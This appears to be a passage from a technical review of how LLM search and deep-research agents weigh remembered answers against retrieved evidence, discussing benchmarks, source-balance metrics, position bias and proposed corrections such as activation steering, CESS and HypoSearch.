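
The third test in *LiveBrowseComp* removed every document that supported the correct answer from the BrowseComp-Plus collection. Irrelevant and misleading documents remained, and the agents were not told that anything was missing. The table compares scores from this test with closed-book scores, where the models answered without search. Each score is the percentage of questions that a model answered correctly in at least one of four attempts. The last column, calculated for this report from the two scores, shows the minimum percentage of the questions a model answered correctly closed-book that it failed to answer correctly with search.

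| Model | Closed-book | Search without supporting evidence | Correct answers lost, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 | 82 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 91 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 | 69 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 | 65 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 86 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 | 76 |

*LiveBrowseComp* attributes this fall to "intrinsic knowledge dependence", in which agents draw hypotheses from memory and search mainly to confirm them. This may describe how they choose queries, but it can't mean that they keep their remembered answers, because an agent that did so would have repeated its closed-book answers and scored about 26. The paper also notes that search seemed to pull agents away from correct answers. On the questions these models could answer unaided, they gave their memory too little weight, which is the opposite of confirmation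 bias.

Some loss of confidence was reasonable. Suppose a remembered answer has a 25% chance of being right, and a normal search finds support for a right answer 70% of the time and never for a wrong one. After a search that finds nothing, the probability falls to

(0.25 × 0.3) / (0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75) = 0.09

An agent that doubts its remembered answer at this point is reasoning well. But the test did not penalise wrong answers, so the agent should still have given that answer unless it had found a more probable one.

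The two conditions also had different instructions. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best guess when uncertain and to commit to it. The standard search prompt told them to give evidence from several sources and avoid unsupported speculation. Part of the fall may therefore come from agents that remembered the answer but declined to give it. The scores don't distinguish these cases from wrong answers.

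Other agents do fail this way. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced an agent's search results with documents that a language model wrote to specification. When all the documents were irrelevant, systems based on GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano mostly abstained or searched until they reached their 100-call limit. Search-R1, a smaller model trained specifically to search, usually answered anyway, and its rate of wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2%.

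Scoring the best of four attempts also inflates what the models seem to know. A model that names a different person each time gets credit if one answer is right, even though it had no settled belief to abandon. The scores also count only correct memories, so they don't show whether agents held on to wrong ones, which would be the more harmful form of the bias. The 2% to 3% that Pagadala and colleagues found without a reminder suggests that this was rare, at least for two smaller models on the same collection.

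Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern without removing any documents. On 366 questions, some of their six agents retrieved a document containing the answer and others did not. The agents that retrieved one answered correctly 73.8% of the time. The others did so 2.2% of the time, so agents almost never answered correctly from memory when their search failed. Three of the six, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, have closed-book scores of 22% to 26% in *LiveBrowseComp*. An agent may fail to find a page because it knows little about the subject, so the 2.2% understates what these models remember overall.

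### When agents keep a correct memory

Agents did keep correct memories in another test by Rousseau and colleagues, in which every returned document was factually wrong. On questions from HotpotQA, a collection based on Wikipedia, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort still answered 60% correctly, and all twelve systems answered at least 10% correctly. Scores fell almost to zero on BrowseComp-Plus, but these systems also scored close to zero there without any documents, so they had few correct memories to keep.

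HotpotQA asks about well-known facts, and many of the false documents were absurd. One described Debussy as a 17th-century Baroque composer who refused to use orchestral colour. The agents had good reason to reject such pages, and earlier experiments also found that models resist implausible claims and hold more firmly to famous facts. Together with the BrowseComp-Plus results, this suggests that a search agent keeps a firm memory when the contrary pages are poor, and gives up a weak one when it can't find support. These results don't show what happens to a firm but mistaken memory when the contrary pages are good.

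### Memory as a guide to searching

Memory can help an agent find the right page even if it doesn't decide the answer. To measure search ability without this help, *LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts published in the previous 90 days. Models scored below 2% on them without search. With search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, 14 to 36 points lower than on the older BrowseComp questions. The two sets were about equally hard for people, who solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the old ones.

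On the older questions, agents often finished within a few searches, as one would expect if they already suspected the answer and only had to check it. These short runs largely disappeared on the new questions, and the models' ranking changed. GLM 5.1 had the best BrowseComp score of the seven open models (68.0%) but scored 33.9% on the new questions, below DeepSeek v3.2, which had the lowest BrowseComp score (51.4%) and scored 37.6% on the new questions. Guessing an answer from memory and then checking it against a page is an efficient way to search, and it is biased only if the agent would have missed or dismissed a page that refuted the guess.

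Liu and colleagues describe one such case. The task was to name the official bird of a state that borders a region of a neighbouring country, with further clues about the state's capital and governor. GLM 5.1 took the border clue to mean that the state was outside the United States and settled on Uttarakhand in India. It then interpreted every remaining clue to fit, and answered with a Himalayan pheasant. Kimi K2.6 listed candidate states, checked each against the clues and found the right one, Idaho, in almost the same number of searches.

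An agent that commits early sometimes does better. On another question, GLM 5.1 fixed on one person early and found the answer in 19 rounds, while Kimi tried new ideas for 90 rounds and failed. Of all 830 questions, GLM correctly answered 109 that Kimi got wrong, and Kimi correctly answered 68 that GLM got wrong. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) proposes that agents pursue several hypotheses in parallel. GLM's mistake about the bird came from misreading a clue rather than remembering a wrong answer, so it illustrates confirmation bias in a search but doesn't show that memory caused the bias.

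### What the studies show about memory-led searching

The evidence that memory guides the search comes mainly from *LiveBrowseComp*. Its query counts support this, and the agents' lower scores on recent questions are stronger evidence because people did equally well on both sets. The paper's test with the evidence removed counts against the further claim that agents defend what they remember. The comparison by Liu and colleagues also counts against that claim, using an intact collection, though it can't show how much memory helped the successful agents write their queries.

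Xiao and Yu show how a guess could hide opposing pages. When the agent includes the guess in its queries, the search tool returns pages that share its words, so the agent never has to reject an opposing page. It remains untested whether a belief learned in training has the same effect, since the guesses in their study came from a user and their search tool matched words unusually literally. Pagadala and colleagues come closest to testing this, and found no loss of correct pages from the search results. But the wrong answers in their study were mostly weak guesses, and their two agents were much smaller than the leading models.

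In the lake example, the agent's remembered answer, "overfishing", is therefore most likely to affect its first few queries. If those queries also return pages about runoff, these studies give little reason to expect a strong agent to keep its original answer just because it remembered it. But if they return only pages about overfishing, the agent can reach a one-sided conclusion even if it reads them all fairly.

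## What long summaries and reports keep and drop

An agent that has opened both the overfishing page and the runoff pages still has to turn them into a report, and every report leaves things out because a long run can gather far more text than it has room for. Omissions are evidence of confirmation bias only if the report drops pages that contradict the model's memory more often than comparable pages that agree with it. Several recent studies have compared what models read with what they wrote. Because these studies didn't collect closed-book answers, they can show that a text is uneven in what it keeps, and sometimes why, but not that memory is the cause.

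### Measuring how evenly a summary uses its sources

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContextConflict, a dataset of 5,781 questions, each paired with conflicting evidence. About half of the questions call for a summary and have no single right answer. In "perspective" conflicts, the sources take opposing positions on a question, such as whether to extend the school day. In "granularity" conflicts, the sources are compatible but differ in detail. In "ambiguity" conflicts, they describe different people or things with the same name.

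To estimate how much each source contributed to a summary, the researchers use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The scorer, a small language model that did not help write the summary, reads some of the sources and calculates how probable the summary's words are. If adding a source makes those words much more probable, the summary probably drew on it. The increase depends on which other sources the scorer already has, so the method averages it over every combination of them.

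Suppose a summary about the lake has two sources. Its score is the scorer's average log-probability per word, which is closer to zero when the words are easier to predict. The score is −3.0 with neither page, −2.0 with only the overfishing page, −2.6 with only the runoff page and −1.8 with both. The overfishing page raises the score by 1.0 when added alone and by 0.8 when added after the runoff page, an average of 0.9. The runoff page raises it by 0.4 when added alone and by 0.2 when added second, an average of 0.3. Dividing each average by their total, 1.2, gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25. The researchers count a negative average as zero.

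The Balance score turns the shares into one number. With the n shares sorted from smallest to largest, and p_i as the share in place i, it is

Balance = Σ (2i − n − 1) × p_i / (n − 1)

For three sources, this means multiplying the smallest share by −2, the middle one by 0 and the largest by 2, then halving the total. Shares of 0.11, 0.20 and 0.69 give (−0.22 + 0 + 1.38) / 2, or 0.58. Equal shares give 0, and a summary that uses only one source scores 1. Despite its name, a higher Balance score means less balance. Yang and colleagues report the score multiplied by 100.

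The score compares individual sources rather than sides. If a report on the five lake pages gave half its weight to the overfishing page and split the rest evenly among the four runoff pages, the two causes would get equal weight, but the score would be 0.375. The score also doesn't identify the dominant source. In the three-source example, it would be 0.58 whether the page with 0.69 agreed with the model's memory or contradicted it.

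### Well grounded but uneven

Of the seven models tested on perspective conflicts, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote summaries with the highest share of claims supported by the sources, 92.5%. But its Balance score of 34.5 was the second worst. A text can therefore be well grounded and still use its sources unevenly, because checking its claims doesn't show what it leaves out.

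A score of 34.5 means the sources were treated unevenly, but it is far from total neglect. Four sources with shares of 0.43, 0.26, 0.20 and 0.11 would score about the same. The other models scored similarly, from 29.8 for GPT-5 to 36.9 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The score also depends on the scorer. The 34.5 comes from the smallest Llama scorer, which has 1 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter Llama scorer gives 26.7, and Gemma-2B gives 17.0, which would make GPT-OSS-20B the most even of the seven models. The rank of Yang and colleagues' main example therefore changes with the scorer, although they write that the ranking of models stays essentially the same. The result for ambiguity conflicts is more consistent. On these conflicts, GPT-OSS-20B was the second most uneven model under all three scorers, and its sources supported 75.3% of its claims.

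Human ratings moderately support the metric. Two people rated how much each source contributed to 108 summaries. They agreed with the metric at 0.50 and 0.52, and with each other at 0.52, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

A more serious problem for studying memory is that Shapley shares measure how closely a page resembles the model's text. If a model writes about overfishing from memory, the overfishing page will make its words easier to predict and will get the credit, even if the model hardly used the page. Memory-consistent pages can therefore look more influential than they were. Asking the model which page it relied on wouldn't solve this, since models often name the wrong one.

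### The advantage of coming first

Yang and colleagues found that all seven models relied more on early sources in their summaries. With Llama-3.1-8B, the first source's average share was 69.0% for ambiguity conflicts (equal use would be roughly 34%), 38.4% for granularity conflicts (roughly 19%) and 35.0% for perspective conflicts (roughly 22%).

When the researchers then shuffled the sources, the first source still had the largest share, at 59.0%, 35.3% and 47.4% for Llama and 55.2%, 27.4% and 46.5% for GPT-OSS-20B. Their interpretation implies that these figures refer to whichever source came first after shuffling. If so, agreement with memory can't explain the advantage, because shuffling gives memory-consistent and dissenting sources the same chance of coming first.

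A smaller experiment on news about abortion shows the effect more clearly. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) sorted 120 articles from six American outlets by whether they supported abortion rights, opposed them or took no side. Ma then grouped them into 40 sets of three articles of similar length, one for each position. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each set in all six possible orders, with instructions to write a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words that represented all sides fairly.

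Ma measured how similar in meaning each summary was to each of its three articles. An article's similarity to the summary was 0.021 to 0.038 higher when it came first than when it came second or third, whatever its stance on abortion. Similarity did not detectably differ between second and third place. Order accounted for a modest 4% to 7% of the variation in similarity. Measures of shared wording and factual consistency showed no reliable effect of order.

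Every article appeared equally often in each position, so Gemini's leanings on abortion can't have produced this result. They could still have biased the summaries, whatever the order of the articles. Ma did not measure Gemini's stance before it read the articles, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model also favoured those that matched its stance.

A search agent's memory can affect the order of its results, because a query that contains the remembered answer can rank pages that agree with it higher. A preference for early pages would then favour the remembered answer, even if the model had no further bias when writing.

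### Steering a model away from the first source

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the advantage of early sources by changing the model's hidden states. They recorded the hidden states for each source alone and averaged them to get a neutral centre. When the model read all the sources together, its hidden state shifted from this centre towards the one for the first source. They calculated the average shift on a fifth of the data, then added a correction in the opposite direction as the model wrote each word. The method, a form of activation steering, needs no further training or labelled answers. The table gives the Balance scores, where lower means more even.

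| Conflict | Llama-3.1-8B | After steering | GPT-OSS-20B | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 41.5 | 30.8 | 39.8 | 28.8 |
| Granularity | 34.4 | 25.8 | 21.8 | 24.0 |
| Perspective | 36.9 | 27.7 | 34.5 | 32.0 |

Steering made summaries more even in five of the six cases but made GPT-OSS-20B's granularity summaries less even. It also improved Llama's accuracy on questions with a single right answer. For example, accuracy rose from 19.5% to 38.7% on questions where the answer had changed over time.

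The method requires access to a model's hidden states, so outside researchers can't apply it to closed models. The neutral centre also gives every source equal weight, including false ones. If three of the four runoff pages were copies of the fourth, the copies would still pull the centre towards runoff. Steering is not designed to remove the influence of memory. The model has the same memory when it reads each source alone, so any effect on those hidden states would also be in their average.

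### Retrieved facts that never reach the report

Agents have more opportunities to drop material in longer research tasks. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) turned Wikipedia articles and their links into 144 research questions with 44,102 checklist items. The agents saw only the questions. For a question about the origins of roguelike video games, one item is that the 1980 game *Rogue* gave the genre its name. An item one link further from the topic is that characters in *Rogue* die permanently, and an item two links further is that players get around this by restoring saved files.

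For 24 questions, the researchers checked both the material that seven models retrieved and the reports the models wrote. Of the items that the retrieved material fully covered, the reports covered 47.0% only in part or not at all. The report lengths in the table are averages over all 144 questions.

| Model | Items kept (%) | Kept, one link away (%) | Kept, three links away (%) | Report length (words) |
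|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 65.6 | 88.1 | 45.8 | 2,302 |
| MiniMax M3 | 56.7 | 79.0 | 35.4 | 1,995 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.5 | 89.8 | 32.8 | 1,477 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.7 | 74.7 | 34.0 | 1,380 |
| GLM 5.2 | 52.0 | 84.1 | 30.1 | 1,599 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7 | 66.5 | 22.9 | 630 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 36.4 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 859 |

Every model kept far more of the items close to the topic than of the distant ones. Much of this selection is sensible, because a reader who asks how a genre began may not need to know how players restore saved files. A report can also drop many details and still cover most of the main directions. Qwen3.8 Max lost about a third of its retrieved items, but its breadth score fell only from 49.4 to 44.4.

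Limited space makes some omissions unavoidable. Each question has about 306 checklist items, and the seven models' reports average fewer than 1,500 words, which leaves fewer than five words per item. The model with the longest reports kept the most. But Gemma kept more than Qwen3.7 Plus even though its reports were shorter, perhaps because it opened only 9 pages per question to Qwen's 24 and so had less to leave out.

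Length explains only part of what reports omit. When Huang and colleagues ran the models again with a target of 1,200 words, Qwen3.8 Max's reports shrank by almost half, and its overall coverage, which combines breadth and depth, fell from 49.1% to 43.3%. Gemma's reports grew from 643 to 1,035 words, but its coverage rose only from 32.1% to 34.0%. Qwen3.7 Plus wrote longer reports and covered slightly less. Across the full benchmark, Grok 4.5 covered 51.0% with an average of 1,732 words, while Perplexity Sonar Deep Research covered 46.1% with an average of 8,987.

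The software around a model also affects coverage. On one set of 24 questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 45.4% coverage when it ran about 10 searches and wrote 1,437 words. It reached 57.1% in a different research system that ran about 134 searches and produced 7,130 words. The model's memory was the same in both, so it can't explain the difference.

These results provide little evidence about how reports treat opposing views, because most facts in linked Wikipedia articles complement each other. A report that omits restored saved files, for example, hasn't hidden an opposing view. The researchers also checked only whether a fact appeared in the report and did not ask the models about the items without the pages, so some of the "kept" items may have come from memory.

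A report can also keep a finding but drop its limits. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (Romanov and Niederer, 2025) describes a test by Peters and Chin-Yee in which models' summaries of scientific articles were about five times as likely as human-written ones to overgeneralise. For example, a summary could turn a finding about overfishing in one bay into a claim about the whole lake. Checking only whether the report mentions the finding would not reveal the change.

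### Scoring neglected evidence

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, examined evidence that agents retrieved but did not use. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has 100 questions. They chose 75 because two other research agents had done especially badly on them, and altered the other 25 to have no answer. The benchmark is therefore a stress test, and its scores don't estimate ordinary performance.

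The researchers split the retrieved documents into passages of 15 sentences, grouped passages with similar content and ranked the groups by relevance to the question. They counted a group as used if any of its passages supported a claim the agent made. The penalty for an ignored group is

size × number of lower-ranked groups used / rank

The penalty is therefore higher for a large, relevant group that the agent ignored while using less relevant material. Suppose a search about the lake produces five groups, and the agent uses those ranked 1, 3 and 4. It ignores a runoff group of four passages at rank 2 and a single passage at rank 5. The runoff group's penalty is 4 × 2 / 2, or 4. The passage at rank 5 has no penalty because no group ranks below it.

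To get a score between 0 and 1, the researchers divide the total penalty by an approximate worst case, in which the agent ignores the same number of groups, but the highest-ranked ones. If the top group has three passages, the worst case here is 3 × (3/1 + 4/2), or 15, so the score is 4/15, or 0.27. The table gives the scores for six agents, and its last two columns show how often each agent ignored small and large groups among the most relevant quarter.

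| Agent | Neglect score | Small groups ignored (%) | Large groups ignored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | 0.10 | 50.6 | 41.1 |
| Qwen | 0.24 | 91.1 | 84.7 |
| Gemini | 0.28 | 79.4 | 67.5 |
| OpenAI | 0.31 | 60.9 | 48.5 |
| Perplexity | 0.39 | 86.7 | 78.0 |
| Grok | 0.48 | 85.0 | 77.5 |

The neglect score penalizes an agent for ignoring relevant material only if it used less relevant material instead, so Grok's score of 0.48 doesn't mean that it ignored 48% of the evidence. Qwen ignored the largest share of highly relevant groups but has the second-lowest score. An agent that used only the top-ranked group would get a perfect score of 0, however much else it ignored. If that group were about overfishing, for example, the report could omit runoff entirely without penalty.

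Salesforce's low score also doesn't mean its research was good. Salesforce answered none of the 25 answerable short-answer questions correctly, and Zhan and colleagues suggest that it had less competing evidence to handle because it retrieved from a narrower range of material.

### Early passages and repeated evidence

Zhan and colleagues report an "anchor effect", in which agents use far fewer passages from the later stages of a run than from the early ones. Neglect scores tend to rise in the later stages, even when the retrieved documents become more relevant. The researchers suggest that agents stop attending to new material once early findings fill their input. Alternatively, later pages may repeat earlier ones, so they would count as relevant but give the agent nothing new to write.

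They also report a "homogeneity bias" towards evidence that appears in many passages. The six agents left 83.6% of small groups unused, compared with 74.4% of large groups in the same range of relevance. Every agent showed this difference, which ranged from 6.4 to 12.4 percentage points.

The way the researchers count use could explain this difference. A group counts as used if the agent uses any of its passages, so a larger group has more chances to count. An agent that ignored each passage 83.6% of the time, regardless of its group, would ignore both passages in a group of two 69.9% of the time (0.836²). That drop is larger than the one observed, even though this agent has no preference for repetition. The calculation unrealistically assumes that the agent chooses each passage independently, but it shows that the evidence for the bias is weak.

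Even if models do prefer repeated evidence, that would be a mistake only if the passages were copies, and the group sizes don't show whether they were.

DeepHalluBench does not connect neglect to prior belief, and Zhan and colleagues state that their framework doesn't diagnose causes in the model's weights. As with Shapley shares, a claim written from memory can make a matching page look used. The score covers claims an agent made during its research as well as those in the final report. If an agent noted the evidence on runoff but later cut it from the report, the runoff passages would still count as used.

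### Different references from identical prompts

Some omissions are a matter of chance. Romanov and Niederer ran the same prompt three times in each of the deep research tools in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, asking for research articles on breaking problems into smaller parts when prompting a model. They compared the reference lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of references two lists share divided by the total number of distinct references across the two. The average index was 31% for ChatGPT, 23% for Claude and 9% for Gemini.

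Even for ChatGPT, the most consistent tool, about 70% of the references in two combined lists appeared in only one of them. The share of each report's references that would change is smaller. Two lists of 20 references with an index of 31% would have nine or ten in common, so about half of each list would change. For Gemini, about five sixths would change. Across all nine runs, the tools cited 157 different papers, and only three appeared in every report.

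A later study, *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (Sharma and Suchdev, 2026), shows how much this depends on the agent. Two agents compared Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses, with 18 runs each across three versions of the prompt. The sources cited in two reports by the same agent overlapped by an average of 44% for an agent based on GPT-5.6 Terra and 5% for one based on Claude Sonnet 5. The GPT agent cited about seven sources per report and relied mostly on nine documents, many of them company filings. The Claude agent cited about 35 sources per report and 391 different ones in total.

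This variation between runs comes from randomness in the model's output, which changes its queries and choices, and possibly from changes in search results. Memory alone can't produce it, because the model's weights don't change between runs. A single report that omits a runoff page is very weak evidence of bias, because the next run might cite that page. Bias would show up as a consistent difference across many runs, such as overfishing pages appearing in nine out of ten reports and equally relevant runoff pages in only five.

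An agent can reach the same conclusion across reports even when it cites different sources. In four of its 18 reports, the Claude agent said which company was growing faster, and it named Alphabet each time. A belief from training could explain this agreement, but so could different web pages repeating the same growth figures, and Sharma and Suchdev did not ask the models for their views before the search.

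### Separating memory from the other causes

If the finished report on the lake covers only overfishing, the cause could be a bias towards pages that match the model's memory, but it could also be length, relevance, order, repetition or chance. The table gives a check for each of these other causes.

| Possible cause | When it could remove runoff from the report | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The report has room for only one cause | Ask for a longer report |
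| Relevance | The runoff pages are mostly about farming | Use runoff pages that focus on the lake |
| Order | The overfishing page comes first | Put a runoff page first |
| Repetition | Most of the pages give overfishing as the cause | Use equal numbers of pages |
| Chance | One run happens to leave runoff out | Repeat the run many times |
| Memory | The model would have answered "overfishing" unaided | Give the same pages to a model that would have answered "runoff" |

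In the original example, four of the five pages give runoff as the cause, so repetition should favour runoff and can't explain its absence from the report. If four pages gave overfishing as the cause and one gave runoff, repetition and memory would both favour overfishing, and readers couldn't tell from the report alone which had led the model to leave runoff out.

The causes can also work together. A length limit forces the model to cut something, and memory may affect what it cuts. Memory can also influence the search queries, which affect the order of the pages and how much they repeat each other. An experiment that fixes the pages and their order isolates the effect of memory on writing but excludes its effect on the search. Pages the agent never opened need a separate correction.

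Researchers could give different models the same pages and compare how many facts each model keeps from each side. Suppose a model that believes the overfishing explanation keeps 70% of the overfishing facts and 40% of the runoff facts, a gap of 30 points. A model that believes the runoff explanation keeps 60% and 50%, a gap of 10 points. Both models keep a larger share of the overfishing facts, so something about the pages must make those facts more likely to be kept. If the two beliefs have equal and opposite effects, the pages account for 20 points of the gap and belief adds or subtracts 10.

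Two models differ in more than one belief, so the comparison would need many questions, and each model's beliefs would have to match different sides on different questions. The records behind *DRBench Pro* are close to sufficient because they link retrieved facts to the finished reports, but researchers would have to add closed-book answers and choose questions on which the pages disagree.

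## Methods for detecting and correcting one-sided use of sources

Researchers have proposed ways to detect one-sided reading from the log of an agent's run and to prevent it during searching, reading and writing. Most tests did not record what the model believed beforehand, so the evidence that these methods would reduce a preference for memory-consistent pages is indirect.

### Estimating the pool from the opened documents

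Suppose ten studies address whether overfishing emptied a lake of fish. Six support the claim and score 1, and four contradict it and score −1, so the mean score is (6 − 4) / 10, or 0.2. An agent that opened only three studies, all supporting, would see a mean of 1.0, and the evidence would look unanimous even though the ten studies are split six to four.

An evaluator who has scored all ten studies can compare the two averages. Evaluators who have scores only for the documents the agent opened can use Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), which Xiao and colleagues developed. It estimates the average score for the whole pool by giving more weight to opened documents that the agent was unlikely to select, much as pollsters give more weight to answers from groups that are under-represented in their sample.

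For example, suppose that at each step the agent selects any given supporting study with probability 0.15 and any given opposing study with probability 0.025, and that it can select the same study twice. In its simplest form, the method divides each selected study's score by the number of studies times the probability of selecting it. A supporting study then counts as 1 / (10 × 0.15), or 0.67, and an opposing one as −1 / (10 × 0.025), or −4. The agent selects a supporting study 90% of the time, so over many steps the average is

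0.9 × 0.67 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.2

An estimate from a short search can be far from the pool mean. Three supporting studies give an estimate of 0.67, while two supporting studies and one opposing study give −0.89.

To steady the estimate, CESS first predicts every document's score from information available before the search. It then uses the opened documents to correct the average prediction. For a document with score Y and predicted score m, which the agent selected with probability p in a round that the search had probability s of reaching, the correction is

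(Y − m) / (N × p × s)

where N is the number of documents in the pool. The factor s allows for evidence that is missing because the agent stopped early. CESS averages these corrections over all possible rounds and keeps only part of the result, about 55% in the main experiment. The full correction is right on average even if the predictions are poor, provided that the recorded probabilities are accurate and the agent could have selected any document. Keeping only part of it gives up that guarantee in return for less erratic estimates.

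No weighting can make up for documents that the agent could never have selected. If three of the four opposing studies in a pool of ten never appear in any search, the scores of the other seven add up to 5, and the missing three could add anything from −3 to 3. The pool mean could then be between 0.2 and 0.8, a range of 0.6, which is twice the missing share of the pool. In such cases CESS reports the bounds instead of a single estimate.

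### Accuracy against simpler estimates

Xiao and colleagues tested CESS on 200 medical questions from MS2, a collection based on systematic reviews, with 3,169 candidate studies. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, searched for four rounds per run. On average, the mean of the opened studies differed from the pool mean by 0.174, while the CESS estimate differed from it by 0.158, which is 9.2% less. Moving the supporting studies from the bottom of the ranking to the top changed the mean of the opened studies by 0.245 and the CESS estimate by 0.148, which is 39.4% less.

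The gains were larger with Open Deep Research, a public agent that searched for documents on 36 debate claims. With the first two documents from each run, CESS cut the error by 60.1%, from 0.573 to 0.229, and the effect of ranking by 87.2%, from 0.585 to 0.075. But the predictions alone had an error of 0.240 and were unaffected by ranking, because they ignore everything the agent reads. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy therefore came from the predictions rather than the reweighting.

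In a longer test of up to ten rounds, an even cruder estimate had a lower error than CESS (0.279 compared with 0.310). It gave every claim the same score, the average from a separate set of claims. The opened documents were more useful on MS2, where the predictions alone had an error of 0.257. The researchers also compared CESS 28 times with a simple method that moves the estimate towards a fixed prediction. At equal error, CESS was clearly less sensitive to ranking in 10 comparisons and clearly more sensitive in none. At equal sensitivity, its error was clearly lower in 3 comparisons and clearly higher in 10.

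CESS also requires information that few people have. For the public agent, the researchers replaced the search tool with one that drew documents from a fixed set and recorded the probability of each choice. Users of commercial research tools have neither these probabilities nor a list of every page the tool could have opened. CESS also measures only which documents the agent opened, so an agent that read both sides of the lake question but left runoff out of its report would pass.

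### Correcting an estimate does not measure an effect

Xiao and colleagues prove that researchers can't use a corrected estimate to measure how much a search policy changed what an agent read. Suppose the agent reads evidence averaging 1.0 when the overfishing studies rank first and −1.0 when the runoff studies do, a difference of 2.0. A perfect correction would return 0.2 in both cases, so the difference would be zero. A better correction removes more of the effect. To measure the effect, researchers have to run the search both ways and compare the uncorrected averages.

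The researchers did this in 4,800 runs on MS2, varying whether the model or a random draw selected the studies and whether the model or a fixed limit ended the search. The differences between corrected estimates correlated at only 0.24 to 0.27 with the measured effect of letting the model select studies. This selection effect was moderately consistent across repeated runs (about 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the effect of letting the model decide when to stop was not (about 0.10).

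The proof also matters for the study of memory. To test whether a belief in overfishing changes what an agent reads, researchers should compare the uncorrected averages of models with opposite beliefs, because CESS would remove the difference they are looking for. Xiao and colleagues did not ask their models for closed-book answers, so their runs can't provide this comparison.

### Separate searches for rival hypotheses

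An agent that includes "overfishing" in every query may never find a page about runoff. HypoSearch, proposed in *Explore Before Committing*, is designed to prevent this early narrowing. When several directions look plausible, a model lists up to five hypotheses and starts a separate search from each. The searches don't share findings, and any of them can abandon its starting hypothesis if the evidence favors another. Each returns a summary of the evidence for and against its hypothesis and any open questions. A final step compares the summaries, with instructions not to rely mainly on a majority vote, and either gives an answer or starts another round.

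The researchers found that a poor early direction caused about 78% of the failed runs they examined on BrowseComp, but only about 6% on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. HypoSearch should therefore help most on questions with many possible starting points. HypoSearch raised Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy on BC-small, a subset of BrowseComp, from 46.7% with a single search to 60.0%.

Much of that gain came from searching more. Running five full searches and keeping the answer with the highest stated confidence scored 58.3%. All the BC-small scores are multiples of one sixtieth, so the set probably has 60 questions. If so, with each of the three models tested, HypoSearch answered just one more question correctly than the better of two methods that use five full searches. It also came first on three other benchmarks, by 0.5 to 4.4 points.

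The reduction in tool calls is clearer. With Kimi K2.5, HypoSearch made 132.5 tool calls per question, compared with about 205 for five full searches and about 42 for a single search. With fewer than four hypotheses, HypoSearch was sometimes less accurate than the methods that use full searches.

*Explore Before Committing* reports no closed-book answers, so it is unknown whether HypoSearch makes a model less likely to favor answers it remembers. HypoSearch should help if the model thinks of runoff as a possible cause, because one search would then start from that word. If the model correctly believes the cause is overfishing, that hypothesis would still get its own search. But the same model proposes the hypotheses and compares the results, so its memory could influence both steps. Instructing the model to read both sides takes much less computation, although it made MiniMax less accurate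 in Xiao and Yu's experiment.

### Judging search results without the search history

In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply their remedy when an agent decides which search results to open. They collected 245 sets of results that were clearly irrelevant to the question. Almost all the models they tested were about 15% to 30% better at rejecting these results when the prompt presented them as outside information than when it showed the model making the search itself.

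Their system therefore hides the agent's search history when the model judges search results, and checks the final answer one step at a time without the rest of the history. With GPT-4o, accuracy on GAIA rose from 54.9% to 61.8%, and the system processed a third less text. The model can mistakenly discard a relevant page when it judges search results.

Hiding an agent's search history targets its commitment to its earlier steps, which Zhang and colleagues explicitly distinguish from confirmation bias. This could stop an agent from defending a query about overfishing, but it would not change the trained belief that prompted the query.

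### Subtracting memory from the answer

A model writes by scoring every possible next word. The decoding method that Jin and colleagues proposed in 2024, called CD2, scores each word once with the documents and once without them, and then combines the two:

score with documents − α × score without documents

Suppose "overfishing" scores 5.0 and "runoff" 4.5 when the model has the pages, and 4.0 and 1.0 when it doesn't. With α set to 0.5, the combined scores are 3.0 for "overfishing" and 4.0 for "runoff", so the model changes its answer to "runoff".

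The difference between two words' scores is the logarithm of their odds. Subtracting half of the memory score therefore reduces the prior weight, as Kawada and Kellis define it, by 0.5. This corrects a model that gives its memory a weight of 1.5, but introduces an error in one that already weighs everything correctly. In the earlier lake example with a prior of 0.8, it would lower the probability of overfishing from the correct 0.63 to 0.46, and the model would wrongly switch its answer to runoff.

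Jin and colleagues tested this version on Llama2-7B, using only questions that the model had answered wrongly from memory. The share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the reply rose from 43.6% to 45.7% on Natural Questions and from 56.6% to 59.3% on TriviaQA. They therefore could not tell whether this version harms answers that the model already gets right from memory.

A second version of the decoding method is for pages that contradict each other. The researchers trained one copy of the model to give true answers and another to give misleading ones, then subtracted part of the second copy's scores from the first's. On Natural Questions, the same measure rose from 42.6% to 72.4%. But fine-tuning on conflicting pages without the subtraction reached 69.8%, so the subtraction added 2.6 points.

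Jin and colleagues found a preference for memory-consistent passages in the same paper, but they did not test whether CD2 reduced it. The method also scores every word twice and needs access to the scores, so it cannot be used with many commercial systems. Activation steering, which made most summaries more balanced, requires even deeper access. The first version is now mainly of historical interest because newer models usually follow a single contradicting page without it.

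### Aggregating claims before writing

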